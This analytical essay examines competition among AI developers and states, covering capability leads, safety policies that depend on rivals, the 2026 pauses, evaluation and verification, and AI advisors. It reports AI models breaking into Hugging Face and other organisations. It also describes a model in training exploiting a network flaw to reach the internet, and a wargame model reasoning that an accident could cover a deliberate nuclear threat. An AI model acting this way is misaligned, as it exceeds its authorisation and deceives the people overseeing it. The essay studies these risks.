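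The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

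The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, a model that replaces the leader after seven weeks scores about 2 points higher. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A 2-point lead may be too small for the tests to measure reliably.

The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI calculates that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models.

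On these figures, the leading American companies are close together and know it, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most recklessness. The American and Chinese governments can see a larger gap between their countries, though its size has varied a lot.

### What rivals still can't see

The index covers only models that outsiders can test. If two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model three months before release and the other one month before, the index shows a tie even though the first company is two months ahead.

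Rivals learn about unreleased models mainly when a developer chooses to talk about them or when something goes wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in a coming model, Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face revealed a different unreleased OpenAI model, which had taken part in the break-in.

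A developer's safety work is harder for others to see than its models' capabilities. The Russian news report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (Профиль) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the models use. A company that skipped such monitoring would save that computing power, and its rivals could not easily tell.

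Plans are even harder to know. A rival may know that a company is two months ahead without knowing whether the company would use that time to run safety tests or to extend its lead.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Two companies have written their rivals into their safety policies, which is the most direct evidence that information about competitors affects safety decisions.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that commitment with ones that depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead with weak precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

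The new promises concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
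| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of its rivals, but its policy never ruled out pausing without a lead over them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table does not cover.

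The first row of the table follows the same reasoning as Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. If Anthropic were delaying an AI model and learned that a rival had caught up, its promise to delay would lapse. In the second row, information would have the opposite effect, because learning that rivals were taking strong precautions would oblige Anthropic to be at least as careful.

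If Anthropic knows little about its rivals, neither promise applies. Ignorance of rivals was the safest condition in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but under this policy it means that nothing binds the company to wait. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will "not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in.

The second promise is especially demanding because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose all of Anthropic's rivals are careful, and it has a 70 per cent chance of getting strong evidence of that for any one of them, independently of the others. With three rivals, it would have the evidence it needs 34 per cent of the time. With five, that falls to 17 per cent.

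GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could force Anthropic to adopt very burdensome precautions or even pause. This gave the company an incentive not to announce it, which could have misled outsiders about the risk. A strict promise can make a company safer if it measures its models honestly, but it also weakens the incentive to do so.

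Critics objected that many people had understood the old policy as an unconditional promise. If a company can add conditions to such a promise when competition gets harder, its rivals have less reason to rely on its next promise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause about rivals too, but a competitor's progress alone does not trigger it. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, provided that it:

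- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to show this.

The reasoning is that strong safeguards at one company achieve less if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

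The last condition keeps developers from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60 per cent. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they block just over 60 per cent. The rival could not use the same clause to weaken its own, because OpenAI's would still be better.

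OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before lowering its own standards, which is a useful protection against rumours and false alarms. But the requirement may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, when their rivals were close behind. This is the best evidence against the prediction that close rivals skimp on safety.

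After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. For two weeks it paused some of the training that prepares models for release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold for longer. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements. Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier work that summer.

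On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. At the end of the month it decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authorisation.

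In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's new requirements were slowing its releases. The company had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

These decisions show that a close race does not always reduce safety to a minimum. The race may still have affected them, because nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused without rivals. Some of the pauses were also short. One lasted eleven days, less than a quarter of the seven weeks for which a model typically leads Epoch's index, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the two-week pause in August. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence because it gives up more than a short pause does.

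The incidents probably explain more of this caution than anything the companies learned about each other. Suppose a pause costs a company 2 in lost business, and another break-in would cost it 50. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 4 percentage points. A close rival might double the cost of pausing, which would raise the threshold to 8 points. But if the company had thought a pause would lower the risk by 1 point, and a break-in raises that estimate to 10, it will pause with or without a close rival.

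On this account, the race still weakens safety, but alarming news about a company's own models can outweigh that effect. Such news cannot arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because its teams already know how much risk remains at each level of precaution. The model also includes only a disaster that harms everyone, so it omits the lawsuits and bad publicity that a developer faces when it is responsible for a break-in at another company.

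Public pressure may have mattered as well. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) noted that the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Politicians in both parties had backed limits on AI development, though Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. OpenAI says it held back the model because researchers had concerns about security. The incidents make that credible, but a company facing new rules also has a reason to look careful.

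Two other explanations would fit the race models. OpenAI may have thought it was far enough ahead to afford a delay. Or each company may have thought it had less to lose by pausing because its rivals were pausing or calling for a slowdown, as in a stag hunt. Neither explains the timing as well as the incidents do.

Some opponents of a slowdown warned that it could let China overtake the United States. Epoch's figures show an average US lead of seven months. An 11-day stop is about 5 per cent of that lead, while a six-month stop would equal most of it and be longer than the smallest lead.

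### Should testers publish what models can do?

If knowledge of a small gap is dangerous, perhaps outside testers should keep their results private. But the testing group METR exists to "have the world not be taken by surprise" by dangerous AI, as its founder, Beth Barnes, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024).

One AI safety researcher argued for publishing in 2023 on the grounds that people who underestimate AI will take too few precautions. A developer may guard a model poorly because it doesn't realise what a thief could do with it. Even a cautious developer may fail if it wrongly assumes the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are also unlikely to act on dangers they don't know about.

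Publication may also attract investment and speed up AI development, but this effect is probably smaller than the benefits. The people pushing hardest for progress already work with the models every day, so published results mostly inform everyone else. One very rough guess is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm.

A more controversial part of the argument is that speeding up some work now would slow progress later, because the easy improvements would already be used up. Suppose speeding up work on AI agents by one day now means half a day less progress later. If a day for preparation is worth twice as much later, when the risks are clearer and more people are working on them, the two effects cancel out. Critics reply that early work also teaches developers how to build better agents, and that the argument assumes the next big advance won't be disastrous.

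Another objection, closer to the race models, is that developers might compete to score highest on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score advertises a powerful model. One proposed remedy is to publish only the best result on each task without naming the model, so that the public would learn what AI can do but not which developer is ahead.

Publishing only the best score would hide less from developers than from the public if each developer knew its own score. A developer that scored 60 when the published best was 75 would know how far behind it was. The leader would know that it was ahead but not by how much, so it would have to guess how much caution its lead allowed. Ordinary product releases would soon reveal much of the ranking anyway.

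The case for publishing test results is stronger in 2026 than the race models imply, because rivals can already see roughly how close they are to each other. They would learn little about the gap from another published test, but a government may learn of a danger it had missed. The case would be weaker for tests of unreleased AI models, because publishing the results could reveal a small gap that rivals did not know about.

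### Making conduct visible

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down and submit its models to outside evaluation. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, and both companies pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them.

Such evaluators could see whether a pause is real, whether staff follow the safety rules and what unreleased models can do. A rival that trusted their reports would have less reason to fear that a cheating competitor was gaining from its restraint. In the earlier example, if evaluators raised Anthropic's chance of getting strong evidence about each careful rival from 70 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting it about all five would rise from 17 to 77 per cent. Anthropic's promise to match their precautions would apply much more often.

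The effect of evaluations on a race depends as much on what the evaluators report, and to whom, as on what they see. Confirming publicly that a company has kept its promises gives rivals a reason for restraint without revealing how far ahead or behind the company is. If the evaluators also publish the scores of unreleased models, they may reveal that the race is closer than it looked.

In its rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic tries to separate criticism, which reviewers may publish, from confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size, which they may not reveal. Reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and may not have a financial interest in the company. The rules require a review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a great deal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also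 request a review of any report, which may be public or private.

News about safety often contains news about capability, so the two are difficult to separate completely. When OpenAI explained why it had stopped some of its work on Astra, it also told its rivals that it had a model with exceptional hacking skills.

Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but they can't guarantee what it will do later. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It published all the changes, and most of those after the first were small. But a rival deciding whether to slow down for a year would want to know that the policy's promises would last that long.

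Governments have less access to each other than evaluators would have to companies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange planned by November. The United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help if an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A quick explanation might stop China from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would be more convincing if it came with technical records that Chinese experts could check.

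The dialogue is less likely to settle what either government would do with a large lead, because a government can promise restraint whether or not it intends to show any. It could still produce an agreement that each side can check.

Research on verifying such agreements focuses on computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, ask for a record of how the owner had used them, and repeat randomly chosen parts of the work to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the record were false, checking 60 random parts would expose at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time.

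This would not reveal undeclared chips, which become more useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would be far too small now, but large enough in four years.

Limits on the amount of training are also easier to check than promises about safety. Inspectors can count chips to confirm that a country has not trained a model above an agreed size, but they cannot tell from the count whether a developer tested the model carefully or what the government intends to use it for. Inspectors might also learn valuable secrets about how the model works, so a government could have the same reason to refuse inspections as the powers that kept inspectors away from their weapons.

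## Which truths AI advisors would give to competing principals

Inspectors and outside evaluators can show a rival only what their host lets them see, but an AI advisor can assess the other side without its permission. The worry is that if two rivals each had an accurate and loyal advisor, each would learn how far along the other is in the race long before it could learn what the other wants.

### What an advisor could find out

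Much of the evidence about a rival's strength is public. Building permits, electricity contracts, job advertisements, shipping records and satellite images all provide information about a new data centre or missile factory, and an AI advisor could compare far more of them than a team of analysts could. It could also search intercepted messages and informants' reports. The CIA economists did this kind of work by hand when they used tail numbers to correct the bomber count.

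Principals can also check forecasts about capabilities. If an advisor predicts how many chips a rival will install by March, its principal can compare the forecast with later evidence. An advisor that is right only 60 per cent of the time has less than a 1 in 200 chance of getting 18 or more of 20 such forecasts right, so a good record over even 20 forecasts is evidence that an advisor is reliable. A forecast of what a rival would do after winning a race can be tested at most once, and too late for the result to be useful.

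This step of the argument is weaker for AI than for warships. A better training method leaves almost no physical trace, so an advisor could count a rival's chips correctly and still misjudge how soon the rival will finish. Some intentions are also easy to check, such as whether a government plans to mobilise this week. The argument works best for long-term aims, which matter most when a rival is deciding how much to fear defeat.

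### What the rival's advisor would help to hide

The rival's advisor would be just as capable. It might suggest spreading chips across several sites, but the chips would still need electricity. A plan known to only a few people is much easier to hide than the chips are. The advisor could also check every speech, budget and memo for anything that contradicts the government's peaceful claims.

Suppose one rival in four is hostile, and that nine in ten peaceful governments have a consistently friendly record but only three in ten hostile ones do. A friendly record then lowers the chance that a rival is hostile from 25 to 10 per cent. If advisors help hostile governments clean up their records, so that eight in ten look friendly, a friendly record lowers that chance only to 23 per cent. In the original worked example, an ordinary country armed when the chance of facing an armed rival exceeded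 20 per cent. Better concealment by hostile governments could therefore keep two peaceful governments arming against each other.

A peaceful government wants its rival to know that it is peaceful, and its AI advisor would help it show this. In Kydd's reassurance game, a costly signal works only if its stakes fall within a certain range, which becomes very narrow when trust is low. An advisor might find a concession in that range when the government alone would guess wrong. It would still need to know how suspicious the rival was, which is also a private belief.

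### Four combinations of truth

The two-team race model shows why the order of discovery could matter. Enmity in that model depends partly on what each side thinks the other would do if it won. Suppose each side believes that the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 1, but accurate knowledge of the rival's aims would reduce it to 0.5. Suppose also that the highest possible capability, *µ*, is 2 and that each side knows its own capability from the start. The table shows the risk of disaster.

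| | Rival's capability unknown | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| **Each overrates the danger of the other's victory** | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| **Each knows the other's real aims** | 0.19 | 0.23 |

These figures are arithmetic on the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, not a published finding. Their model has no mistaken beliefs about enmity.

The risk is lower when rivals know both each other's capabilities and each other's aims than when they know neither. But if capabilities become clear first, the risk rises from 0.33 to 0.42 and stays there until the rivals understand each other's aims. If they understand each other's aims first, the risk never rises above 0.33. Partial understanding is enough to prevent a net increase, because once capabilities are public, enmity only has to fall from 1 to about 0.76 to bring the risk back to 0.33.

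The table's figures change if the rivals really are that hostile. If each already knows this, learning the truth about intentions changes nothing, and publishing capabilities still raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42. If each had wrongly believed that enmity was only 0.5, learning the truth would raise the risk from 0.19 to 0.33 when capabilities are private, and from 0.23 to 0.42 when they are public. A government would still want to know, because the risk of disaster leaves out the harm a hostile rival could do by winning safely. Yet in the model, each side's average payoff falls from 0.41 to 0.33 when both learn the truth and capabilities are private.

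The risk also depends on *µ* and on what the rivals know at the start. If *µ* is 1, publishing capabilities leaves the risk at 0.67 when enmity is 1, and cuts it from 0.56 to 0.42 when enmity is 0.5. If *µ* is 2 and neither side knows even its own capability, the risk starts at zero. An advisor could then raise it by telling its principal how capable the principal's own programme is.

### Whether the other side knows

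The lower row of the table assumes that each side knows the other has learned the truth. Suppose instead that capabilities are public and each advisor correctly tells its principal that the rival is less dangerous than the principal feared, but neither principal knows that the other has heard this. The risk stays at 0.42 because the leader sets its precautions according to how bitter it thinks the laggard is, and that estimate hasn't changed.

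If one side's change of mind becomes known, the risk falls to 0.32, because that side is the laggard half the time. Each government therefore gains when its rival feels reassured, but only if it knows that its rival feels reassured. Private advice reduces the risk much more when capabilities are also private. Each side then takes somewhat more care regardless of what it thinks the other has heard, and the risk falls from 0.33 to 0.23, not far above the 0.19 in the table.

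A government might try to infer what a rival's AI advisor had said by putting the same questions to the same model. Current language models are too inconsistent for this to work well. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They repeated every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

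The advice also depended on which state was asking. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear strategies. The researchers varied the state and the wording of the question, but not what the state knew about its rival.

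### What better advice could put right

The race model leaves out bad estimates, which caused many historical scares. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.8 but a false alarm makes it believe its lead is only 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader will choose a safety of 0.2 instead of 0.8, so correcting the error cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. If advisors mostly corrected errors like this, accurate news about capabilities would do more good than the table suggests.

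Advisors would also reveal that some gaps are too wide to close. When *µ* is 2, the leader is far enough ahead to take complete precautions in a quarter of races if enmity is 1, and in 56 per cent if enmity is 0.5. Better knowledge of intentions therefore makes news about capabilities more likely to be calming. This holds only if the laggard can't gamble on an inferior version of the technology that might cause a disaster of its own.

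In a stag hunt, a rival's intentions depend on what it expects, so an accurate forecast can help bring about what it predicts. That remains true even if advisors learn, as some hope, to read intentions from very large bodies of evidence, such as decades of budgets, speeches and military exercises. Baliga and Sjöström recount how envoys from Corcyra told Athens that war with Sparta was coming anyway, so Athens should take them as allies and act first. Corinth's envoys urged the Spartans to stop waiting while Athens grew stronger. The warning to Athens proved right, but acting on such warnings helped to cause the war.

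Two honest advisors could lead their principals either to arm or to show restraint. If each predicts that the other side will arm, both principals arm and both forecasts are correct. If each predicts restraint and its principal believes it, both principals hold back and the forecasts are again correct. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine which forecasts the advisors give.

A rival's good intentions may also matter little when a state's plans depend on acting quickly. In 1914 Russia assured Germany that its mobilisation was not aimed at Germany. But German plans required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. An honest advisor in Berlin could have judged the assurance sincere and still reported that waiting would ruin the plan.

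AI advisors could make a government's promises easier to check. The government could let a rival's experts examine its advisor's instructions and records, or question a copy of it, to see whether anyone had asked it to plan an attack. They couldn't inspect a human minister's memory this way. But the government might keep a second advisor for such plans, or change the first one after the inspectors left. Inspection could also expose secrets in the records, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

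One way round this would be for both sides to build and test an automated inspector that examines everything but reports only whether it found a violation. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked on a similar principle. Advisors might well recommend such deals. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options. The models did so in 14 of 24 responses about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

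### What simulated crises have tested

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well models predict each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which was worth 1,000 points. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

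Deadlines exposed the limits of this skill. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models, but it won six of the eight with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to victory a turn before the end and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened all-out nuclear war and won. The deadline had changed the consequences of restraint, so GPT-5.2's record no longer predicted its behavior.

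This matters for AI advisors because news about capabilities can have the same effect as a deadline. A rival may have been cautious for years because it thought it had time. If its advisor reports that it is about to lose, its intentions may change overnight, and the other side's accurate picture of them would then be out of date. The evidence is thin, however, because Payne's deadlines were tied to particular scenarios and each pair of different models played only six games.

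The games also included accidents that replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. 86 per cent of games had at least one accident, and the models sometimes took advantage of them. In one case Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A loyal advisor may therefore see a reason to withhold a truth that would calm the other side.

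Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, came closer to testing the effect of information. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 short games, with each model facing copies of itself. In every round, the players chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while peaceful.

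| What the players knew or could do | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length of game unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81% |
| Two players, public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players, told the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |

Every game had a limit of ten rounds, so the last condition changed only what the players were told. War was already frequent, and telling both players the true limit made it certain. In the models' reasoning, neither side had a reason to stay peaceful in the last round, so neither had one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the two-player games of unknown length, but it went to war in all 20 games when it was told the length.

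The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Players sent their first messages as they chose their first actions, and could read them only in the next round. In games with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first round, compared with 51 of 52 in games without them. Most of the improvement therefore came before either player had read the other's messages. Knowing that a public channel existed, or just reading instructions that mentioned one, seems to have mattered more than anything the players learned through it.

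Neither study varied what players knew about a rival's capabilities or intentions. A direct test of the argument would give some advisors accurate reports on capabilities, some on intentions, some on both and some on neither. It would also vary whether each side knew what the other had received.

### What principals do with unwelcome advice

An accurate report helps only if the principal acts on it sensibly. The Kaiser dismissed his ambassador's correct warnings about British opinion and eventually replaced him. An AI advisor is easier to replace than an ambassador, and a leader who dislikes its answer can ask again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

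The most dangerous news to give a competitor may be that it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that people who were behind chose unsafe development more often, even though it raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. A government or company that could pass part of the damage on to others would have less reason to avoid unsafe development.

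The models in Payne's games could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them, however badly it was losing. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 described its own mistakes accurately but kept making them.

The instructions a principal gives its advisor may matter more than the facts it supplies. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation, including a warning that adversaries may find offensive weapons threatening, reduced the average escalation score by 8 per cent. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57 per cent.

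Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One model and ten runs of each version of the game are too little evidence for that conclusion. Their result is also evidence against it, because if a sentence or two can make an advisor much more peaceful, a leader who wants support for an attack can probably write a sentence that makes it much more aggressive.

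### When accurate advice is to hand over control

Even sensible principals with excellent advisors may reach an outcome neither wants. Suppose two governments must each decide whether officers will review military decisions or leave them to a faster AI system. If both keep the review, each gets 3. If both hand over control, each gets 1. If only one hands over control, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each advisor will correctly recommend handing over control, because that is better whatever the rival does, and no report about the rival's strength or aims changes that recommendation. If both governments follow the advice, each gets 1 instead of 3.

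Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of pressure will affect much of society. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that let AI decide, and states that rely on people for defence or administration will fall behind states that don't. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each system do what its designers intend.

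Advisors could be an early part of this process. Politicians might still make the formal decisions while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Anyone reviewing that advice might need another AI to understand it. In a race, review also slows a principal down, so one that usually finds its advisor right will be tempted to stop checking and let it act.

Kulveit and colleagues' possible remedies include AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests, and better AI tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. In the example, such tools could help the two governments find an agreement to keep officers in charge, though each would still gain by breaking it unless the other could detect the breach and respond. They expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome these limits are, the stronger the incentive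 to get around them. They also acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their case rests on incentives and historical comparisons rather than on measurements of influence that people have already lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. The pressure to hand over control also depends on the AI being good enough to justify it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven language models in simulated AI races with two to five companies and found that models could recall the rules well but still be poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs.

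If such errors reduced the payoff for being the only government to hand over control from 4 to 2, each government would prefer to keep its officers in charge as long as the other did. The example would then be a stag hunt. An advisor that could confirm that the rival's officers were still making the decisions would give its principal a good reason to keep its own officers in charge.
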